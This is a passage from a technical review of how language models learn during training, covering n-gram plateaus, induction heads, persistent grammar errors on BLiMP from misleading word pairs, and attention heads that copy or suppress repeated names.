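On this task, a two-layer transformer first gave all tokens equal probability, then followed the unigram estimate for a long time, and then switched quickly to the bigram estimate. By the end, its first layer attended to the previous token, and its second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Researchers call this two-step mechanism, which one-layer models never learned, an induction head.

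Edelman and colleagues then trained models on chains in which all tokens are equally common in the long run, which made unigram counts useless. These models learned the bigram solution much faster and spent little time on a plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the unigram solution delays the bigram solution, but it isn't conclusive, because changing the chains may also have made the bigram pattern easier to detect. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests a related cause. The first layer gets a useful gradient only once the second layer has begun to find the right pattern. Until then, the first layer's gradient favors the current token, which leads to the unigram solution.

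Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training can stay at such a solution for so long. The gradient on a weight θ is the average over contexts of

Σₛ (p̂(s) − p(s)) · ∂ log p̂(s)/∂θ

where s runs over the possible next tokens, p̂(s) is the model's probability for s and p(s) is the true one. Suppose the right answer depends on the last two tokens, but the model has reached a bigram solution in which both p̂ and its derivative depend only on the last token. Contexts from the same source that end in the same token then share the same derivative. Their errors cancel, because the bigram prediction is correct on average across them. The gradient is therefore almost zero even though the prediction is wrong in most individual contexts.

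The cancellation is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. In practice, random variation between batches or the curvature of the loss eventually moves the model off the plateau. Varre and colleagues trained a small transformer on a task with five tokens, in which each token depended on the previous two. Both of its first-layer heads attended to the previous token throughout a long plateau in the loss. One head then shifted to the token before that, and the loss dropped. The theory explains the plateau, but it does not show that a model without the bigram solution would have learned faster.

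Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a bottleneck that does not depend on any competing solution. In their main task, a one-layer transformer reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. The model quickly learned to copy the first number, and then its loss stayed flat. During this plateau, it mostly repeated one token, and its internal vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

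Attention was already moving toward the right positions while the loss was still flat. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to those positions by ten from the start of training, the model learned faster and its vectors collapsed much less. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau longer. Starting with attention weights from a trained model shortened training considerably, but starting with the trained feed-forward layer or embeddings did not. Learning where to attend was therefore the slow part of this task. The model kept its partial solution, which was correct but incomplete.

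Repetition and parallel vectors also appear early in the training of full-size language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the vectors started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo 2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not change the attention of these larger models, so the evidence about what causes a plateau comes only from small models trained on artificial tasks.

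### What it means to leave the n-gram stage

After the n-gram stage, longer contexts change a model's predictions, but the model still uses n-gram statistics, many of which are sound. The effect of a spurious dependency depends on which prediction the model favors when the short and long contexts support different ones. If such conflicts are rare, the average loss is a poor measure of how the model resolves them.

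Michaelov and colleagues found some evidence that simple statistics keep too much influence on models' predictions. Late in training, the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would suggest. However, many five-word sequences are too rare to count reliably, so even an ideal predictor would give some weight to word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues cite stronger evidence from earlier studies, in which larger models with more training still predicted common word sequences where these were wrong, and sometimes did so more often. They also cite Chang and Bergen's finding that bigram circuits in transformers persist through training, although they become less effective and less distinct.

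The output matrix also changes most around the end of the n-gram stage. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) traces features of this matrix, which are recurring patterns in its weights, across checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the largest reorganization came between steps 512 and 1,600. This interval overlaps with the rise in loss on n-gram text and with the end of the learning-rate increase. Some features peaked early and then decayed in the 160-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, but nearly all persisted in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

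The share of features that count as decaying depends heavily on whether the analysis includes the first checkpoints. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the share was 24 percent with all checkpoints and 0.02 percent when the analysis began at step 256, so most of the decay involves features from the very start of training. The analysis does not identify which features represented misleading word pairs.

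### The German context neuron

An early feature can also survive by becoming part of a later mechanism. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. One neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward layer) in layer 3 is active on German text and mostly inactive on English. In the finished model, it directly raises the logits of common German words and allows neurons in later layers to complete German trigrams, or three-token sequences.

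At around the tenth checkpoint, while the learning rate was still rising, the model could already predict the German trigrams and had a neuron that distinguished German from English. But these two parts of the mechanism worked independently. To show this, Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron by fixing its activity at its average on English text, and measured how much the loss rose.

| Checkpoint | Increase in loss on German text after ablation |
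|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% |
| 100 | more than 10% |

For a set of 189 trigrams, the ablation barely changed the loss before checkpoint 30 but more than doubled it by the end of training. The model's predictions of these trigrams had come to depend on the language of the text, even though its performance on them without the ablation barely improved over the same period.

Quirke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this dependence prevents text in other languages from activating the trigram neurons. If they are right, the model uses the longer context to apply a short-range statistic only where it is relevant. Both "removal" and "suppression" describe this poorly, because the trigram neurons still contribute in German text and no separate component has to outweigh them in other text.

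Most of the other early language detectors stopped working between checkpoints 10 and 15. In total, 229 neurons could distinguish German from English at some point in training with an F1 score above 0.85 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect), but few of them had any noticeable effect on the model's predictions when ablated. Quirke and colleagues also chose the trigrams by looking for cases in which the main German neuron mattered, and they studied only one small model. It is unknown how often early n-gram features become part of later mechanisms in this way.

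## Grammar errors from misleading word pairs: which stay and which are corrected

Manna and colleagues based their explanation of the Patrick error on a survey of all 67 BLiMP sets. They trained a 12-layer model of Meta's OPT design on the BabyLM corpus, 100 million words from sources such as conversations with children, film subtitles and books, and tested checkpoints from step 100 to step 30,800. In 24 of the sets, the model favored the ungrammatical sentences early in training and, by their measure, still did so late in training.

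### Sorting the classes by when the model got them right

At each checkpoint, Manna and colleagues calculated a perplexity gap for every class:

gap = log(Σ perplexity of grammatical sentences) − log(Σ perplexity of ungrammatical sentences)

Each sum runs over the 1,000 pairs in the class. Lower perplexity is better, so a positive gap means the model favors the wrong sentences. The paper averages the gap over the first 30 percent of checkpoints and the last 30 percent, then groups the classes by the signs of the two averages.

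| Early gap | Late gap | Pattern | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Correct early and sustained | 34 |
| Positive | Negative | Corrected late | 9 |
| Positive | Positive | Wrong early and sustained | 24 |
| Negative | Positive | Right, then wrong | 0 |

Manna and colleagues count 34 early correct classes in their tables but 33 in their discussion, and only 34 brings the total to 67. The model eventually corrected one of the 24 classes it got wrong early on, which tests subject-verb agreement with irregular plurals. Over the last five checkpoints, the grammatical sentences in that class had lower perplexity than the ungrammatical ones. The model was still wrong on the other 23 classes at the end.

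A few sentences with very high perplexity can decide the sign of the gap for a whole class. Suppose that in 999 pairs the grammatical sentence has a perplexity of 100 and the ungrammatical one 120. In the last pair, a rare word raises the grammatical sentence's perplexity to 50,000, while the ungrammatical one has a perplexity of 100. The model is right on 99.9 percent of the pairs, but the gap is +0.22, so the class counts as wrong. Averaging the difference in log-perplexity across pairs would avoid this.

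The run was also short. Manna and colleagues planned to raise the learning rate gradually for 32,000 steps, so it had not reached its full value when their analysis stopped at step 30,800. By then the model had processed about a billion tokens, or several passes through the corpus, but it still scored lower overall on BLiMP than the 5-gram model that Warstadt and colleagues had tested. The label "sustained" is therefore based on one small model, trained once, that still had much to learn.

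### The Bigram Hypothesis

Manna and colleagues propose that a model gets stuck when word-pair statistics make it strongly prefer the wrong sentences during the n-gram stage. They call this the Bigram Hypothesis. In their account, the pressure to correct this preference comes late and is weak, so the model needs a great many steps to overcome it.

The two Patrick sentences differ in two word pairs. "Is about" outnumbers "is irritating" by 649 to 1. "To" follows "irritating" about three times as often as it follows "about", but this helps the grammatical sentence only slightly. The bigram perplexity is 1351.2 for the grammatical sentence and 96.1 for the ungrammatical one.

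By the same counts, those two word pairs alone make the ungrammatical sentence about 216 times (649/3) as probable as the grammatical one. To reverse the preference, a model must make the ending, "talk to" with no object, more than 216 times as probable after "irritating" as after "about". A model that made it 100 times as probable would have learned a good deal about missing objects but would still fail the pair. Manna and colleagues scored only whole sentences, so their results don't show whether a model ignores the missing object or gives it too little weight.

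Manna and colleagues argue that the imbalance between raising predicates, such as "about", and predicates such as "irritating" is a real feature of English. Raising predicates combine with almost any statement, while predicates like "irritating" require someone who can be irritated, so they fit fewer situations. In other classes of sentence pairs, the imbalance comes from the test's vocabulary. One pair contrasts "Robert has saluted" with the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to". The bigram perplexities of the parts that differ are 5112.0 and 83.8, because "salute" is rare and "go to" is extremely common. The test could just as well have used a common verb in the grammatical sentence. Manna and colleagues set aside the class containing this pair and four others for such reasons. They also set aside nine classes in which the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences barely separated.

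### How well the hypothesis fits

For the remaining classes, Manna and colleagues judged by inspection which sentences the word pairs should favor. Their judgments matched the model's behavior in 12 of 14 wrong classes and in all 30 correct ones, but they already knew how the model had done in each class. One of the 12 matches also relies on three-word sequences, and they marked it as doubtful. They planned to fit an actual bigram model to the BabyLM text and compare it with the OPT model class by class. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published version of the study with that test.

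The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from related classes where the same word is right in some and wrong in others. "About" and similar words are wrong in the class that includes the Patrick pair, which the model failed, and right in a companion class, which it passed. Four other classes test the choice between "that" and a question word such as "who" after a verb, where "that" is far more common. The model was right from early on in the two classes where "that" is correct and wrong in the two where it is not. A model that always preferred the more common continuation would produce the same pattern, so success in half of these classes is not evidence that the model had learned the grammar.

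A class on questions comes closer to an experiment because its nouns vary in number. It contrasts sentences like "Which dogs did Ann see?" with ungrammatical ones like "Which did Ann see dogs?" The sequence "see dogs" is good English on its own, while "see dog" is not. The model failed the class overall, but Manna and colleagues report that it was strongly correct on the pairs with singular nouns, where the local sequence is itself ungrammatical.

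Two classes on reflexive pronouns go against the hypothesis. In one, the grammatical sentences have a personal pronoun where the ungrammatical ones have a reflexive such as "himself". Personal pronouns are much more common, yet the model favored the reflexives.

Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, fitted real n-gram models to the same corpus for a different purpose. Their bigram model chose the right sentence in 59.6 percent of BLiMP pairs, and longer n-grams did hardly any better. They report separate results for only six classes, so they offer just a partial check. The table shows the three on which GPT-BERT, the strongest model they trained, did worst. (GPT-BERT learns both to predict next words and to fill in hidden ones.)

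| Class | N-gram model | GPT-BERT | OPT model of Manna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about part of a clause that serves as the subject | 26.3% | 36.4% | Wrong |
| "There" with quantifiers such as "all" | 66.7% | 23.6% | Wrong |
| Echo questions ("Roger has noticed whose rivers?") | 82.1% | 33.7% | Right |

Local statistics explain the errors with subject clauses, as Manna and colleagues had judged, but not GPT-BERT's errors in the other two classes. Păpușoi and Nisioi also point out that in 22 BLiMP classes, both sentences of each pair contain the same words in a different order. Differences in word frequency cancel out, so these classes would be a good place to test the Bigram Hypothesis.

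The timing only partly fits the hypothesis. Manna and colleagues looked for the step at which each class's average gap changed most, and concluded that the model's grammar took shape in a critical phase ending around steps 5,000 to 7,000. For the 24 wrong classes, the average was step 5,542. But 18 of them had their largest shift by step 2,300 and the other six at step 7,650 or later, so no class had its largest shift near the average. The early shifts came within about 75 million tokens, which is plausible for a bigram stage. The class with the Patrick pair had its largest shift at step 13,000, far later than the hypothesis would suggest.

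Manna and colleagues did not apply their word-pair analysis to the nine classes that the model corrected late, although these could show what makes an error reversible. Three of the nine test agreement between a determiner and a noun with an adjective between them, as in "these old dogs". The model was right from early on in all four classes without the adjective. A model can rule out "these dog" from a word pair, but it needs three words to rule out "these old dog". To correct its errors in these three classes, the model may have needed only a slightly longer n-gram.

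### Errors that later training corrected

Another small model corrected an error that the OPT model kept. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. One BLiMP class tests a restriction on forming questions. Its ungrammatical sentences contain sequences like "revealed who", where the grammatical ones have "revealed they". Accuracy on this class rose from an average of 29 percent over steps 100 to 300 to an average of 79 percent over the last 400 steps. The OPT model still got this class wrong after training on five times as much text. The two studies differ in training text, learning rate and scoring, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

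Muckatira and colleagues tested whether models learn particular phrases before the grammar behind them. For each minimal pair, they extracted the shortest phrases that contain the contrast, such as "this sketch" and the ungrammatical "this sketches". They called a pair exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise. They defined the lag as the number of training steps between the checkpoint where exposed pairs reached 80 percent accuracy and the one where unexposed pairs did.

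They also needed to rule out that any two groups of these sizes would show such a lag. For each class and run, they therefore reassigned the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes, and measured the lag each time. If c random splits had a lag at least as long as the real one, then

p = (c + 1)/1,001

| Class | Lag in steps, by run | Runs with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, noun varies ("this sketch") | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
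| Determiner and noun, determiner varies | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, verb varies | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, noun varies | 300, 900, not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" with raising predicates | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

These figures come from the model with 60 million parameters. In five of the six classes, it first got pairs right when their exact phrases had appeared in its training text, and only later did so for new phrases. However, random splits control for group size but not for word frequency, and phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words. Muckatira and colleagues also excluded 27 classes in which accuracy never reached 80 percent, so their results describe how errors fade but can't be used to estimate how many do.

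In the "this sketch" class, the model at first clearly preferred the wrong form. Its accuracy was 21 percent at step 100, 17 percent at step 200, 70 percent at step 500 and 90 percent at step 2,000. Over the same period, attention from the noun to the determiner in one early-layer head rose by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This looks like the mechanism behind the correction, but Muckatira and colleagues did not ablate the head. The initial preference may have disappeared, or the new attention may only outweigh it.

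Accuracy can also fall before it rises. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) wrote *ZhoBLiMP*, a Chinese counterpart to BLiMP with 118 classes, and trained models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 3 billion tokens. The average learning curve was U-shaped in at least four areas of grammar. Linguists have described similar curves in children, who may say "went" at first, then "goed", and then "went" again.

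To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined how a model with 410 million parameters handled one class of sentence pairs, which contrasts sentences like "That man will do what?" with unacceptable ones like "Any man will do what?" They split each sentence into the noun phrase and the rest, and measured separately how much the model favored the acceptable version of each part.

| Tokens processed | Noun phrase | Rest of the sentence |
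|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1 million | Comes to favor "any man" | No preference |
| 10 to 100 million | Shifts toward "that man" | Little change |
| From about 100 million | Favors "that man" | Comes to favor the acceptable sentence |

Accuracy dropped when the local preference formed and recovered after both preferences had reversed. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn about phrases first and whole sentences later. But part of this recovery didn't require learning about whole sentences, because the preference within the noun phrase also reversed. The early preference for "any man" may have been a poor estimate that more text corrected. More text can't correct the preference for "is about" in this way, because that statistic is accurate. The same split would also show whether the OPT model gives any weight to the missing object in the Patrick pair.

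The evidence from larger models concerns meaning more than grammar. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models can identify who does what in a sentence. For example, after "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", the model should give "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "Nancy". If "provided" is changed to "received", the right answer is Nancy. A model that always picks the first name gets every "provided" question right and every "received" question wrong.

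Oba and Sugawara measured bias as the difference between these two scores. They calculated a second measure by swapping the names or nouns. In a sentence about a teacher and a student, for instance, a model may choose the teacher as the one who teaches, regardless of what the sentence says. During the training of OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both measures started low, rose and then declined toward the end. This pattern was clearest for ordinary nouns when they swapped the nouns, and for labels like "Name B" when they compared the two questions.

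A low value can mean that a model has no bias or that it is guessing, because a guessing model scores about 50 percent on both versions. Accuracy, which distinguishes the two cases, kept improving from about 10 billion tokens until the end of training, so the late decline in bias reflects better answers. Bias was still falling long after average accuracy on BLiMP had leveled off, having reached about 80 percent by 50 billion tokens and risen only one or two points after that.

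### Word-order rules and hierarchical rules

In natural text it is hard to count how many sentences contradict a shortcut. Artificial tasks allow researchers to set that number. A common one asks the model to turn a statement into a question:

My unicorn who doesn't sing does move.

The correct rule for turning a statement into a question is hierarchical. It moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule, based only on word order, moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions all come from statements like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where both rules give the same answer. The test questions come from statements where the two rules give different answers.

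Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that transformers can move away from the word-order rule if they are trained for long enough. Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers learn this rule, but they had stopped training too soon. The 2023 study trained models with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten runs for each depth. When accuracy on questions like those in training peaked, early in the runs, the best depth averaged less than 40 percent on the test questions. By the end, it averaged nearly 90 percent. In a second task, the model changes a verb to the present tense, and the shortcut is to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, as in "My zebra behind the peacocks smile". Average accuracy on this task rose from below 50 percent to nearly 80.

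Murty and colleagues call this late change structural grokking. "Grokking" is the usual term for generalization that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. Structural grokking occurred in most runs at intermediate depths, but rarely or never in the shallowest and deepest models.

Long training is not enough, though. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) showed that the outcome depends on which other sentences the model is trained on. The usual training set for the question task also contains statements that the model only has to repeat. Some of these have a clause in the middle of the main clause, a structure linguists call center embedding, as in the unicorn sentence above. To predict the main verb, the model has to keep track of the subject across the embedded clause.

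Qin and colleagues varied the statements but not the questions, with 50 runs for each mixture. No run learned the hierarchical rule when none of the statements had center embedding, but most runs learned it when all of them did. The repeated statements contain no information about how to form a question, so the model must have learned a general way of relating words in one task and applied it to the other.

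When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, models trained on the same data could learn either rule. Some runs settled at 0 percent on the test questions and others at 100 percent, while many went back and forth without settling. Training loss and accuracy on familiar questions were steady and nearly identical in all runs, so a researcher who monitored only these would not know which rule a model was using.

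The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the statements had center embedding but fewer than 5 distinct structures, models memorized the structures and applied the correct rule only to those. Training was unstable with between 5 and 20 structures. Models reliably learned the hierarchical rule with 50 or more.

Qin and colleagues conclude that a model changes gradually from one rule to the other only if the training data support both. When the data clearly favor one rule, the model learns that rule from the start. Their models had at most six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and they caution that the results may not hold for larger models.

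### What decides whether an error stays

The more strongly a word pair favors the wrong sentence, the more strongly the rest of the sentence must favor the correct one. If the pair favors the wrong sentence by a factor of 5, moderate sensitivity to grammar is enough to reverse the preference. For the Patrick pair, the rest of the sentence must favor the correct version by a factor of more than 216. None of these researchers varied the strength of a word pair while keeping the grammar the same, so this part of the explanation still rests mostly on arithmetic.

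Larger models make some of these errors less often, but not reliably. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, compared several models on BLiMP classes that models tend to fail. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of their comparisons. "Only" refers to pairs like "Only the doctors who Ann trusts have ever complained" and "The doctors who only Ann trusts have ever complained". "Himself" refers to pairs like "It's himself that Tom admires" and "It's himself that admires Tom".

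| Model | Training text | "Only" | "Himself" | "There" with quantifiers | Subject clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 100 million tokens | 20.9 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10 billion tokens | 57.8 | 36.2 | 23.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | over 15 trillion tokens | 61.3 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | over 15 trillion tokens | 63.8 | 49.6 | 57.6 | 49.9 |

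The OPT model was wrong on all four of these classes. The Llama models are not far below chance, but the larger one is close to guessing on two of the classes and does worse than the smaller one on three. In Chinese, Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit of size for one kind of error. On pairs like "No one ate more than nine candies" and "No one ate at least nine candies", the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 31.5 percent, while the version with 32 billion parameters scored 71.2 percent. Liu and colleagues did not know whether all the Qwen models had the same training data, so size may not be the only cause.

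Larger models can also take longer to correct an error. In most of the classes Muckatira and colleagues studied, their 35-million-parameter model reached 80 percent on unexposed pairs before the 130-million-parameter model did. They suggest that a smaller model has less room to memorize and must find general patterns sooner. But they trained the largest model at half the learning rate, which could also explain the delay.

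Longer training can mean taking more steps on the same text or reading more text, and both help. Liu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens. It scored about 73 percent on their Chinese test after one pass and 77.3 percent after four, close to the 78 percent it reached after a single pass through a billion tokens. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test with 50 kinds of minimal pair, reports that accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and that larger corpora help even when the number of training steps is the same. Reflexives and questions remained difficult in Romanian too.

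More training can also undo a correct preference. The OPT model had no class that went from right to wrong, but other models became less accurate on some pairs. In one class on quantifiers, the accuracy of Muckatira and colleagues' 60-million-parameter model rose from 38 percent to a peak of 93.5 percent and then fell to 64 percent. Renduchintala and Bhatia found that GPT-2's accuracy on the "himself" pairs improved early in training and then declined.

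The clearest experimental evidence concerns the amount of contrary data. Renduchintala and Bhatia took the nine classes on which their small GPT-2 model scored below chance, eight of which are among the 24 that the OPT model got wrong. For each class, they used a language model to write documents containing sentences of the difficult type. They then trained a new GPT-2 from scratch, replacing a small part of its 100 million tokens with these documents. When the documents made up 1 percent of the tokens, the training text contained about 3,000 of the difficult sentences.

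| Class | No targeted text | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" | 20.9 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "Himself" | 37.2 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| "There" with quantifiers | 23.4 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| Questions with "ever" ("Had Bruce ever …?") | 30.8 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Reflexives with a misleading noun nearby | 49.0 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

Accuracy improved in eight of the nine classes, though it stayed below 50 percent in two of them. Adding unrelated text from the same language model did not have this effect. About 30 sentences of the "himself" type, or 0.01 percent of the text, raised accuracy from 37 to 72 percent, whereas a hundred times as much ordinary text had made no difference. The ninth class, in which a reflexive must agree with a distant subject rather than a closer noun, did not improve with any amount of added text tested.

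A similar share of contrary data was not enough in the question task. When Qin and colleagues used center embedding in 1 percent of the statements and simpler structures in the rest, models trained on enough different structures settled on the word-order rule. The results may differ because Renduchintala and Bhatia added examples of the construction they tested, while the statements used by Qin and colleagues support the right rule only indirectly.

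Direct examples can also raise a test score without teaching the rule, because they change the local statistics. After thousands of sentences with "It's himself that" followed by a name, a model may favor that sequence just as it favors "is about", because the words often appear together. Renduchintala and Bhatia scored whole sentences, so their results don't show whether the model learned the rule or only the word sequence. They also mixed in the targeted text from the beginning of training, so their experiment is evidence that a small amount of data can prevent such errors. It doesn't show whether the same sentences would correct a model that had already learned the wrong preference.

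## Copying a repeated name, and the attention head that later suppresses it

Most of the work on grammar errors measured which sentence a model favored, which cannot show whether training removed a wrong preference or only outweighed it. Dahiya and Blondin studied an error that small models make early and later correct, and they intervened on individual attention heads at both stages. Their test sentences look like this:

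When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The next word should be "Mary", but early in training, Pythia models give "John" a higher probability. Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave".

Copying a name from earlier in the text is usually a good guess, since a person mentioned once is likely to come up again. It fails here because John is the one giving the drink. Dahiya and Blondin measured how much copying hurts performance on this task, but not how much it lowers the loss on ordinary text, so they tested only half of the definition of a spurious dependency.

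### The dip below chance

The logit difference (LD) here is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which LD is positive, so guessing gives 50 percent. The prompts vary which name comes first, so a model can't solve the task from word order alone. The "floor" is the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy.

| Pythia model | Floor | Accuracy at the floor | LD at the floor | LD at the end of training |
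|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | step 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| 410M | step 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | +3.093 |
| 1B | step 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | +3.226 |

Over the same period, the 160M model got better at predicting text in general. Its loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the floor and 2.68 at step 10,000.

The dip concerns which of the two names is more probable, and it would rarely be visible in text the model wrote. At the lowest point for 160M, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4 percent and the correct name 1.2 percent. On 98.7 percent of prompts, the most probable next token was neither name (a generic word such as "the" can also follow "to").

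All nine PolyPythias runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested showed the dip, with accuracy falling to between 14.7 and 36.3 percent. It also appeared with new names, new sentence templates and two-token names. On 34 sentences they wrote by hand with more varied syntax, the 160M model got only one right at its lowest point. The curve resembles the U-shaped ones for Chinese grammar, except that accuracy here starts near chance.

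### Erasing one mention at a time

To locate the misleading information, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at one position in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model and let the rest of the network run normally. For the second "John", they used either the state from a matching prompt with a different name there ("Alice gave a drink to") or a random vector of the same length. At other positions, they used only random vectors. The table shows how much each replacement changed LD.

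| Position | Replacement | Change at the floor | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | Matching prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | Random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of the repeated name | Random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Correct name | Random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first mention | Random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

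At the floor, erasing the second "John" made the model favor "Mary" on average. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered LD from +3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors worked as well as real states, so the effect came from destroying information about "John" rather than from inserting "Alice".

The large negative effect at the end is unsurprising. Only the second mention shows who is giving the drink, so any model that solves the task must use it. The positive effect at the floor is more informative, because it means that the model's information about the second mention pushed it toward the wrong answer.

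### The heads that copy the name

Replacing a whole state does not identify the components responsible, so Dahiya and Blondin tested every attention head separately at the floor. They kept a head if replacing its output raised both the correct name's probability and that name's lead over the stronger of two wrong names, the repeated name and a name absent from the prompt. In the 160M model, 21 of 144 heads passed. They then tested the same 21 heads on other names and templates.

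For the main test, they replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over many prompts in which no name was repeated. This control-mean replacement raised LD by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. The increase is about as large as the floor deficit at 160M, but about 40 percent of it at 410M and 70 percent at 1B. The comparison is rough because the deficits come from different prompts, but other components probably contributed to the error in the two larger models.

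The result was specific to these heads in the released 160M model. Dahiya and Blondin compared them with 200 sets of heads from the same layers, matched for attention to the names and for the size and direction of their output. On a new group of prompts, the selected heads had an effect of 1.092, and no comparison set exceeded 0.056. In a second 160M model, which they trained themselves and saved every 50 steps around the dip, the selected heads had an effect of 0.319, barely above the 0.316 of the strongest comparison set.

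To test whether these heads copy "John" or raise its logit for some other reason, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that the heads used from the first mention with those for a different name. In the 160M model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257. The logits changed in the same directions in the other models, so the heads copy whichever name is at that position.

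A different explanation would be that the model notices the match between the two mentions and gives the name an extra boost. If z is the logit of a name, the boost is

z(both mentions) − z(first only) − z(second only) + z(neither)

The interaction between the two mentions was −1.052 in the 160M model and negative in every other model tested, so the two mentions together added less than the sum of their separate effects.

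The model had information about the repetition even when its accuracy on the task was lowest. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the study, found that a linear classifier could tell from the model's state at the second mention whether the name was a repeat, with 99 percent accuracy during the dip. The same classifier reached about 89 percent on an untrained network, so most of that accuracy is little evidence of learning. Dahiya and Blondin then removed the direction that such a classifier relied on. Accuracy on the task fell further, to as low as 23 percent, so the information about repetition was not causing the errors.

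### The head that later lowers the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the head that contributes most to the right answer in the finished model. They ablated each head in turn and chose the one whose ablation lowered LD most. In the 160M model, it is head 9 in layer 8, counting from zero. They then examined this head in earlier checkpoints.

| Step | Attention from the final position to the second mention | Direct contribution to the repeated name's logit |
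|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The head was almost inactive when the model was most often wrong, and it became active as accuracy recovered. The equivalent heads in the larger models followed the same pattern. Their attention to the second mention rose from 6 percent when accuracy was lowest to 34 percent at the end of training in the 410M model, and from 1 percent to 53 percent in the 1B model.

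Such timing could be a coincidence, so Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the floor checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. The share of the gap closed is

(LD with the transplant − LD at the floor) / (LD at the end − LD at the floor)

| Model | LD at the floor | LD with the transplant | Accuracy with the transplant | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
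| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 68.7% | 35% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 89.3% | 68% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 81.0% | 41% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed at most 11 percent of the gap. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the 160M model at 36.3 percent accuracy, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the later one. In the 410M model, adding the final weights of eight heads that raise the correct name's score increased the share of the gap closed from 68 to 88 percent.

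The early copying heads kept their weights in this experiment, so it creates a case of suppression, in which those heads continue to copy but one head learned later outweighs them. Ordinary training could also change the copying heads, so it may have corrected the error differently.

### Copy suppression as a general operation

Some heads also lower the probability of a copied word outside this task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analyzed head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" because the model is predicting that word, then lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

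To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except copy suppression. They compared the result with replacing the head's output by its average:

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(output averaged)

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. The share was 76.9 percent on ordinary web text.

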